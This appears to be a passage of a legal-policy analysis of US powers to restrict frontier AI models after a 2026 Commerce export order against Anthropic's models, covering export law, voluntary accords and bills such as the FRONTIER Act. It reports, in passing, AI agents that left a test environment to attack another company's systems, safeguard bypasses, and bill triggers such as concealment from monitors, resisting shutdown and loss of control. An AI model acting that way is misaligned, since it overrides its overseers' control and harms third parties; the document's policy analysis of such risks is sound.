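This is good evidence about the outputs in Amazon's report, but it does not cover everything the government might reasonably have feared. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A different bypass might give users more of that ability. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself, and it had a strong interest in a reassuring result because two of its products were off the market.

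The government's evidence is harder to assess. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed the evaluation to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers from the same centre tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. These statements are compatible, since strong safeguards can still leave too much risk if the underlying capability is dangerous enough. But without a published evaluation, outsiders cannot check whether that was the government's reasoning.

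Hoefer identifies the policy choice in the dispute. A government can restrict only models that add materially to what an adversary could already do, or it can restrict any model with a sensitive capability, whatever else is available. Anthropic's comparison is relevant only under the first rule. Hoefer thinks there are serious arguments for both. Controls on a widely available capability burden American firms for little gain, but a government that waits for proof of novelty may act after the capability has spread. The second rule would cover nearly every frontier model, and it is also much easier to administer because officials need not know what every other model can do.

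A published standard would settle which rule applied. Anthropic is drafting one for safeguard bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score each bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone could discover it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would score low on added capability. The draft is useful for companies deciding how fast to respond, but it doesn't specify what score would justify a government order.

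### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on one section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and one regulation under it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce sends is-informed letters fairly regularly, mostly to stop sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. No previous letter was as broad as the one to Anthropic.

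Part of 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) describes an is-informed letter almost exactly. It allows the Secretary to use interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". But those controls apply to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which requires the president to lead an interagency process to find emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The process must consider what other countries are developing and whether export controls would slow the technology's spread, and it must include a period for public notice and comment.

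In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed such a process. Kessler later testified that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. That may be right for is-informed letters in general, but it fits poorly with section 4817, under which an interagency process comes before the control.

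Commerce could reply that it need not identify each model by name. In November 2018 it asked for public comment on a list of candidate technologies that included neural networks and deep learning. But that request did not decide which technologies to control, so Commerce would have to show that it later identified a category that includes these two models. It would also have to show that it considered likely users and uses when it set the level of control, as the section requires. A single rule for every foreigner suggests that it did not distinguish among them.

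The second provision, 15 CFR 744.22, is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets the agency tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach the military intelligence services of listed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The agency can do this without an interagency process or public comment. The power also has a firm basis in statute. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) traces the rules on military intelligence to an express instruction in the 2018 act, and another section of that act, 50 U.S.C. § 4813(a)(15), provides for notices to individual companies.

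Commerce's best argument for the letter's breadth is the risk of diversion. Russian military intelligence would open an account under a false identity in a friendly country, so a licence requirement limited to Russia would achieve little. If Anthropic could not tell a Canadian programmer from a Russian officer posing as one, every foreign account carried some risk. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported offensive capabilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

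The argument would apply equally to American customers, because a Russian officer could just as easily pose as an American. The regulation also defines military-intelligence use narrowly, as work on weapons and other listed military items in support of an intelligence service. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick did not explain which such uses the models enabled. The rule's licensing procedure, which Lutnick told Anthropic to follow, does not suit ordinary customers either. An applicant must supply all it knows about the military-intelligence use in question, and for a customer such as a Toronto law firm there would be nothing to report. The agency also reviews every application with a presumption of denial.

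### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Both provisions cover only exports, re-exports and transfers. When a customer in Canada types a question and Anthropic's servers in the United States return an answer, the model stays in the United States. Commerce's power over most of the people it cut off depends on whether this counts as an export.

For users inside the United States, Commerce needs the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's home country. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works with the model's weights receives technology in this sense, so Commerce had a solid claim over the company's foreign staff. But as Rozenshtein notes, a control limited to weights would not affect ordinary customers, and it could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

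Commerce's past practice is the main obstacle to going further. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote use of software as not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the agency's website when the letter went out. In a 2016 rule, the agency added that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Fable 5 customers see the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or code.

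One way round this is distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, giving someone access to the model starts to resemble transferring it. *Harvard Law Review* answers this argument well by comparing the model to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The rules exclude object code from deemed exports, even though programmers can sometimes, with much work, reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat with Fable 5 a release.

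Rozenshtein offers Commerce a better argument that treats the model's answers as the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A working exploit, or instructions for building one, might qualify, and the customer certainly receives it. This theory fits the actual danger because it would restrict the exploits themselves. An article in Just Security also argues that frontier models can probably generate controlled technical information, but it adds that rules written for single transfers between known parties are a poor fit for unlimited answers to anonymous users.

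The theory would support a much smaller order than the one Lutnick issued. He restricted the models as a whole and named no controlled item that their answers related to. Most answers from Fable 5 have nothing to do with weapons or intrusion. To justify blocking all of them, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed.

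Commerce could also use the general powers in the 2018 act. The U.S. Code directs the president to regulate exports of items and certain activities of US persons, wherever they are, including support for foreign military intelligence services. An order based on the power over activities would not depend on the meaning of "export", because Anthropic is a US person and serving a model is an activity. But the order would cover only support for those services, and Lutnick framed his letter in terms of exports.

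Congress was already considering an amendment, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled items that could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, and the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows that its supporters used a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. In the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the sponsors of the Senate version acknowledged that the 2018 act "does not explicitly address" remote access. Critics of the Anthropic letter treat the bill as an admission that Commerce lacked the power. Courts usually give little weight to unenacted bills, since legislators may propose one to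 confirm an existing power rather than create a new one. Still, the bill and the advisory opinions together make it hard to claim that the law had always covered hosted software.

Anthropic would have had weak arguments too. The regulations exempt software that a company has published widely, and *Harvard Law Review* calls this a plausible way to avoid the controls. But it would be hard for a company to claim this exemption while also arguing that its customers never receive the model.

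Commerce could probably have restricted foreign employees' access to the weights. It had an arguable case for controlling a defined class of answers or service to customers with suspected links to listed intelligence services, but a poor case for requiring a licence for every prompt from every foreigner. Even a valid order would have been an odd operating limit, because export law does not prevent an American from using the full model to attack an American hospital.

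Mayer Brown suggests a more regular method, in which BIS could publish technical thresholds for dangerous models in a temporary category of its control list, so that all developers would know what triggers a control. The Biden administration had prepared a rule with a category for model weights, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. A new category would control access to hosted models only if the law treats access as an export.

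### The Legion lawsuit

One customer, Legion, sued the United States over the export controls on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington (*Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States*). Legion is an American company that builds software for litigators and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes its claim that losing Fable 5 caused "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm.

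MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that a model and its answers are "informational materials", which the International Emergency Economic Powers Act protects from control. Section 4817 contains a similar limit, since the Secretary cannot use it to control any technology described in the emergency act's list of exceptions. *Harvard Law Review* nevertheless describes the protection as a limit that the export regulations lack. If Legion was right about informational materials, one of Lutnick's two legal grounds failed under its own wording.

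No court ruled on any of this. Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after the government rescinded the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). A plaintiff who withdraws this early can usually sue again, but Legion no longer has an order to challenge.

The next challenger will face the same difficulty. Eighteen days is too short for most litigation, and the 2018 act exempts decisions under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its usual judicial review provisions (50 U.S.C. § 4821). A challenger therefore cannot demand the advance notice of a suspension that other licence holders can, and has to argue that Commerce acted entirely outside its statute or violated the Constitution. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, negotiated instead, and HSF Kramer advises other companies that negotiating may bring faster and better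 results than suing. If companies follow that advice, courts may never rule on the legal theory behind the June letter.

### Executive Order 14409 and the release of GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary scheme for frontier models. The order directs agencies to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask for that decision, give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to trusted partners, and choose those partners together with the government. Agencies had 60 days to design the scheme, so it did not yet exist when Anthropic released Fable 5.

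The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing did not help Anthropic because it covers only what the frontier-model section itself authorises. According to the text in the Federal Register, the order preserves every power that agencies hold under other laws and denies private parties any right to enforce the order. Commerce could therefore disregard the spirit of the disclaimer if it had authority under another statute, so the main question is whether it did.

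OpenAI took the voluntary route with GPT-5.6. Mayer Brown quotes a 26 June announcement by an unnamed developer that had previewed its next models to the government. The developer said that, at officials' request, it would start with a few trusted partners, and that it had told the government who they were. It called the arrangement a short-term step and the strongest path to wider availability within weeks. HSF Kramer cites reports that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 while officials evaluated security concerns. Axios adds that OpenAI considered the reviews unsustainable.

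This operating limit restricted which class of user had access, and neither the announcement nor the reports mention a legal order. OpenAI's wording does not make clear who chose the partners. The company may have shared the list with officials to inform them or to ask for their approval. A source had told Axios that the partners were government-approved.

### When a negotiated limit becomes a condition

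A company is free to refuse a request, but by late June that freedom looked doubtful. According to Sacks, Anthropic had refused a request to fix or withdraw its model and then received an order that took both its newest models off the market. In July, Kessler was asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. He replied that developers now understood that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose makers ignored the route in the executive order.

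Regulators with clear powers also negotiate. When Maine Yankee's owner promised to run its reactor at lower power, the nuclear regulator could have ordered the same reduction, so the owner's consent mainly saved time. California's motor vehicle department could suspend Cruise's permits but apparently could not order Cruise to halve its fleet, so that agreement filled a gap in the department's powers. The gap was wider in the AI cases. The limits on GPT-5.6 and the stricter classifier for Fable 5 both applied to American users, although export law could not have required that even on the government's reading.

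A reasonable test is therefore to compare the limit with what the official could lawfully have ordered. If the company accepts no more than that, its consent takes the place of a formal procedure. If it accepts more because the official threatens to use some other power, the limit is a condition imposed without statutory authority. On this test, Fable 5's new classifier looks like a condition, since Anthropic adopted it while Commerce was keeping the model off the market. The commitment of computing power looks even more like one, because a licensing agency that demanded it openly might have to satisfy the Supreme Court's rules on demanding property in exchange for a permit. However, Anthropic presents its commitments partly as a continuation of earlier work and partly as its own proposals, and it had independent reasons to fix a known bypass.

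It is less clear whether official pressure led to the cautious release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI may have wanted one anyway, and three months later it restricted Astra's cyber abilities without any reported order. Outsiders often cannot tell whether such a decision reflects a company's own judgement or its fear of the regulator. The courts would have to decide whether official pressure of this kind violates free-speech or due-process rights.

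These arrangements also have weaknesses for the government. OpenAI's announcement contained no test for ending the restriction and no penalty for breaking it. If the company had added 50 customers without telling anyone, officials could only have complained or threatened a different measure. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States has no trusted, standard process for evaluating such risks and no proportionate remedies, so officials fall back on emergency controls and closed-door pressure. A licence with adjustable terms would have given Commerce an intermediate option between these.

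### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

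These terms concern how companies supervise themselves, and none of them caps what a model may do. A cap needs someone other than the developer to check the developer's measurements, and an external auditor could do that. If the auditor reports only to the company's board, a regulator would need a separate legal power to obtain the results.

### Other existing federal powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defence orders ahead of civilian ones and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. It allows control over general distribution in the civilian market only for materials that are scarce and essential to defence (50 U.S.C. § 4511). This limit weakens the argument that an official could allocate a model to approved users, because the act is meant to secure supplies and a dangerous model is not in short supply. The president could perhaps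 reserve data-centre capacity for the military, but that would leave less for everyone else without making any customer's model safer. The act's power to collect information is more useful. President Biden relied on it in a 2023 order requiring reports on the most powerful models, including safety test results, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Congress must periodically renew most of the act's powers.

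The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows the president, after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, to block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. *Harvard Law Review* notes that sanctions on Russia under this act already cover some cloud-based services, so an order to stop serving named countries or people would have a precedent and would not depend on whether the service counts as an "export". The act's exception for informational materials might defeat such an order. The order would also have to address the foreign threat, so it could not set a general limit on what Astra does for domestic customers.

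The government can require any limit it likes on the AI models it buys for its own use, but in 2026 it sought fewer restrictions. HSF Kramer describes proposed contract terms that would let agencies use the AI tools they buy as they wish, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on its own restrictions. A federal judge in California appeared unconvinced that the label rested on a credible threat, according to Law360's *Judge Wary Of DOD Excuse For Anthropic Security Risk Label*. A divided panel of the D.C. Circuit later ruled that the Pentagon was justified in excluding Claude from its supply chain (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*), and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government's choice of suppliers does not directly restrict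 what Anthropic sells to anyone else, but the prospect of losing federal business gives officials another means of pressure.

Consumer protection law comes closest to an ordinary power over AI products inside the United States. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has used this power to limit an AI system already in use. In December 2023 it charged the pharmacy chain Rite Aid with using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Under the settlement, Rite Aid may not use the technology for surveillance for five years and faces penalties if it does.

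To bring a similar unfairness case against a frontier developer, the Commission would have to prove substantial harm to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that the product's benefits do not outweigh (15 U.S.C. § 45(n)). If criminals attacked a hospital with the help of Astra, the Commission would have to stretch the statute, because the hospital is not OpenAI's customer and the criminals cause the harm directly. Deception is a simpler charge. If OpenAI told the public that it blocked most exploit requests and then quietly stopped blocking them, the Commission could treat the statement as a false claim about the product. The Commission could therefore enforce a limit that OpenAI had announced, but OpenAI could avoid the charge by announcing a looser limit before making the change.

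## Bills before the US Congress and state laws in force

No existing federal statute clearly lets an official, rather than the developer, choose the limit for customers inside the United States. Several bills in Congress would change that. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the most detailed one, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July 2026. They drew it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

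### The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a frontier model, its release or its internal use. The Secretary must find that the activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must take one of three forms:

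- The model gives help that is not publicly available with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident rule does not cover harm that accumulates across separate incidents. If 2,000 criminals each used a model to steal $1 million, the total would be $2 billion, twice the threshold, but the Secretary could act only by treating the thefts as one incident.

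The definition also excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. When Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June, the company replied that rival models could find the same software flaws. That reply would not satisfy this exclusion, because Anthropic would have to point to a source such as a website or a textbook. Anthropic could still argue that a rival's public chatbot makes the help "publicly available", which would take that help outside the first form of incident.

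An order under the FRONTIER Act may cover only particular people or categories of people, particular purposes or particular means of access, and it may depend on whether specified safeguards are in place. Commerce could therefore prohibit exploit-writing for everyone except vetted defenders, or cut off automated access through the programming interface without affecting ordinary chat. The Act lists these kinds of limits, whereas in the EU the Commission would have to argue that the word "restrict" covers them.

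An order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, unless the order provides otherwise. It binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them. It probably does not bind someone with no connection to the developer who downloaded the weights before the order and runs them independently.

The bill would cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would run most of the scheme and could raise that threshold but not lower it. A model trained below the threshold would therefore be exempt even if it had a dangerous capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan saw the same weakness in California's vetoed SB 1047.

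### Orders, hearings and court review

The Secretary begins with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer normally gets notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. The Secretary can skip these steps if the risk is too imminent, but must explain why in writing. Every order must describe the restriction, the criteria for lifting it and the conduct that creates the risk. If the developer could remove the danger, the order must also describe how.

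A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the application. At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. If the developer applies on the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30, only five days remain to issue a final order. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

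A final order lasts 90 days and needs a full written finding. The Secretary may renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but every renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. Congress must receive each order within three days. The Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions where necessary, but not provisional ones.

Developers have the least protection during the first 45 days. The Commerce Department holds the hearing, before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary picks. Courts may not review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on a claim that the act or the Secretary's authority violates the Constitution. June's export restrictions lasted 18 days, and a section 8 order of that length would also end before a judge could consider whether the evidence justified it.

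The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within ten days. The court can overturn the order if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, and the losing side can appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

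Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. No other statute could authorise such a limit unless it expressly referred to section 8. Commerce could not have used an export letter for such an emergency, but could still have used one against a separate danger, such as diversion to a foreign intelligence service. Giving a different reason would not avoid the clause, which applies if catastrophic risk is a "substantial part" of the ground. The clause also covers "any action" with the purpose or effect of limiting a model, so a developer could argue that it prohibits threats and informal pressure as well as formal orders.

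### How the bill uses evaluations

Under the bill, every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, including the results of its assessments of catastrophic risk. A knowingly false statement in the report is a violation. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a framework that sets out their risk thresholds and how they test models against them. They must comply with this framework and pay for an independent audit of their compliance each year.

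Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also retain an independent verification organisation. This private body, licensed by the Under Secretary, judges whether the safeguards are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. It is entitled to unredacted records and access to systems, and it reports to the developer and the department at the same time, at least every six months.

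The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) explained the June draft's use of private bodies by arguing that they are more agile than a federal regulator and can draw on the same technology as the AI companies. However, the developer chooses its own examiner, so an examiner that wants to be chosen again has a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill sets rules on conflicts of interest and requires the Under Secretary to revoke an examiner's licence if models the examiner verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the examiner had reported the fault, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored.

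If a verification organisation determines that a model's safeguards fall short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can act without a referral and doesn't have to act on one.

For lesser faults, the organisation recommends corrective action. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the organisation then has seven days to judge whether that is adequate. The bill does not expressly require the developer to adopt the recommended measure. If the organisation recommended that OpenAI shorten Astra's unsupervised runs and OpenAI preferred better monitoring, the Under Secretary would learn of the disagreement but could not impose the shorter runs.

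If the Secretary has published methods for judging the risk, the department must apply them in a technical assessment before making a finding. But the bill does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, and without them no assessment is required. The bill also gives the department no express right to test a model itself. The department can demand a new assessment from a verification organisation, but only for the very largest developers, so for the others it would depend heavily on what they report.

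### A four-hour limit as a standing margin

Could the Secretary use section 8 to set a permanent limit below the level at which a model becomes dangerous? In OpenAI's trials, Astra broke into a hardened kernel within 12 hours. Suppose a verification organisation found that Astra could attack hospital networks without human oversight and kill more than 50 people, but only in runs of 12 hours or more. Suppose also that the Secretary wanted to require a person to approve the work every four hours, indefinitely. The eight-hour margin would allow for testing errors and better tools in future.

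Section 8 covers this kind of restriction. Its list of possible limits does not mention the length of a run, but the list is not exhaustive, and a restriction can be defined by the absence of a safeguard, such as a person's approval. The limit also fits the danger, because an event counts as the second form of incident only if nobody was meaningfully overseeing the model.

The imminence test is harder to apply. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is already a risk of future harm, so on a literal reading the risk must exist today but the attack could be years away. Courts normally follow a statute's definition over a word's everyday meaning, so the Secretary has a respectable case. The developer would answer that every existing risk is "present", so this reading would leave the word "imminent" with no effect. It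 could add that the bill treats imminence as urgency when it lets the Secretary skip notice. The developer's reading suits an emergency power better. The drafters could remove the doubt by stating how soon the harm must be likely.

Even if the Secretary passed this test for runs of 12 hours, the order would lapse unless the department kept renewing it. To hold the limit for the first year, the Secretary would need at least four written findings, one for the final order and three for renewals. That is burdensome but possible, because the bill does not cap the number of renewals.

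The rescission clause prevents the Secretary from keeping the standing margin. The Secretary must lift an order "in whole or in part" to the extent that the restricted use would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. If OpenAI showed that eight-hour runs were safe, the Secretary would have to allow them, even if a four-hour limit seemed more prudent. OpenAI could apply for rescission at any time and would get a decision within 14 days. If it met the order's criteria for lifting the restriction, perhaps by adding a better classifier, the whole limit would end.

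The Secretary could defend a smaller margin as an allowance for measurement error. If the testers thought the true danger point might be as low as six hours, a seven-hour run would still carry a foreseeable and material risk. A five-hour run would not, and tools that nobody has built yet would be a poor reason to prohibit it. So the Secretary could impose a four-hour limit while the evidence showed that longer runs were dangerous, but could not keep it as a standing margin. By contrast, Maine Yankee's power reduction stayed in force until the owner proved that higher power was safe.

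A lasting limit could instead come from the developer's framework. If OpenAI wrote a four-hour limit into its framework, the act would require it to comply, and the Attorney General could seek an injunction and penalties of up to $1 million a day. The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for frameworks and might require each one to state a safety margin. A rule that fixed the same number of hours for every developer would be harder to justify, because the act mostly requires developers to explain their own methods. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls the Under Secretary's rule-making authority "narrow". OpenAI could also change its framework later, provided it published a justification within 30 days.

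### Three other federal proposals

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would require the National Security Agency to review models before release, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Politico reported this on 16 October, and CNA published a Reuters summary of the report, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

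| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Duration | Partial limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | Yes, expressly |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A listed incident that has already occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | No end date | Yes, because the action must be proportionate |
| American AI Security Act | Planned release of a covered model, or of a substantially modified one | NSA, through its recommendations | Review of 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension | Possible, if the NSA recommends them |
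| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Presumably for the judge to set | Suspension, unless the judge can order something narrower |

The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The operator would have to be able to stop the system, cut off users' access, and suspend particular accounts or patterns of use. When writing the detailed rules, Homeland Security would also have to consider less drastic steps, such as slowing the system down, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability or going back to an earlier version. The clause on emergency orders allows any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which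 should include these steps, though the clause does not list them.

Four kinds of incident trigger the power under this bill if they happen outside structured testing: interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control. OpenAI's finding that Astra had reached the Critical level would therefore not have triggered it. After an incident, Homeland Security could impose a four-hour limit with no end date, so this bill could support the standing limit that the FRONTIER Act could not. The department would need to show that the limit was still proportionate to an incident that might be months old.

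Lieu presented the bill as a response to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. In Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), he said that the government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would cover that incident, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The first objection is weaker, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and the agents left that environment when they attacked another company's live systems. The model's unreleased status is a more serious problem, because the bill covers technology that a company makes available to others. Homeland Security could try to close this gap when it updates the definitions by rule,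 which the bill requires every year.

A developer could also object that the threshold for an order is too low. Concealment counts without any minimum harm, so an agent that hid a single action from a monitor could expose its operator to an order. The main protection is that the order must be proportionate. The operator may ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and five days without a reply counts as a refusal. The operator can seek review in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The penalty for defying an order is up to $20 million a day.

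The American AI Security Act is the closest of these proposals to a licence. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model and to information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, so a recommendation to let only vetted defenders use the model to write exploits would work much like a licence condition. The bill requires no finding of imminent danger, so it suits a limit with a safety margin better than the FRONTIER Act does.

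President Trump's June executive order rejected mandatory preclearance of this kind, and a wait of up to 60 days would be a serious delay in an industry that releases models every few weeks. Gottheimer replies that voluntary testing can't replace national security oversight, and that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to do the NSA's job. He told New Jersey 101.5, in *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, that the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation". Developers may release a model if the government misses its deadline, which protects them from an endless review but means that an overworked NSA could lose its power over a dangerous model by running late. The bill is also weaker after release. If a new method of misuse appeared but the developer had changed nothing, the model would not return for review, because there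 would have been no substantial modification.

Anthropic's draft uses the same thresholds of death and damage as the FRONTIER Act, under which the Secretary restricts the model and a court reviews the decision later. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic's draft would instead require Commerce to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and that no other federal agency could suspend it. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

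Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has an interest in a check on Commerce, which had kept the company's two newest models off the market that summer. The check is still defensible, since a judge would have tested the government's evidence in June before customers lost access. It need not be slow, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in other emergencies. A bigger problem for operating limits is that the draft is about halting a model. A judge who could only suspend Astra or do nothing might do nothing, even if a narrower limit was clearly justified.

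### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not let any official limit a deployed model's capabilities. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, publish reports on new models and notify the state of serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including for a breach of the developer's own framework. If OpenAI promised in its framework to keep exploit-writing from ordinary customers, California could penalise it for breaking that promise, but could not require it to make the promise in the first place.

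New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes disclosure duties close to California's. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that prohibition. A developer might have had to restrict its model to comply, which would have been the closest any of these states came to a cap.

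Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315 with the other two as a closely related statute that the FRONTIER Act is meant to preempt, meaning that federal law would override it. The preemption clause concerns transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The grouping suggests that SB 315 also regulates what developers disclose and who checks them, but the statute could still contain a power to limit a model.

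California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies offer voluntary certification to AI developers. Certified developers would have had a defence against some injury claims. If a body withdrew its certification, the developer would have lost this defence but kept its right to run the model.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas of disclosure, audits and incident reporting. This prohibition expressly includes any state requirement to obtain outside approval before release, so a state licence for frontier models would probably be preempted. A state law that directly limited unsupervised runs to four hours is less clearly preempted, because such a limit does not concern any of those three areas.

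Preemption has drawn more criticism than the emergency power. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn a floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance. The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects than the draft, but its preemption clause has no end date, while the draft's would have expired after three years. Trahan's office answered critics of the draft by saying that state attorneys general could receive developers' reports and enforce the federal rules themselves, though this role would not let a state demand a stricter limit.

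### Where the bills stand

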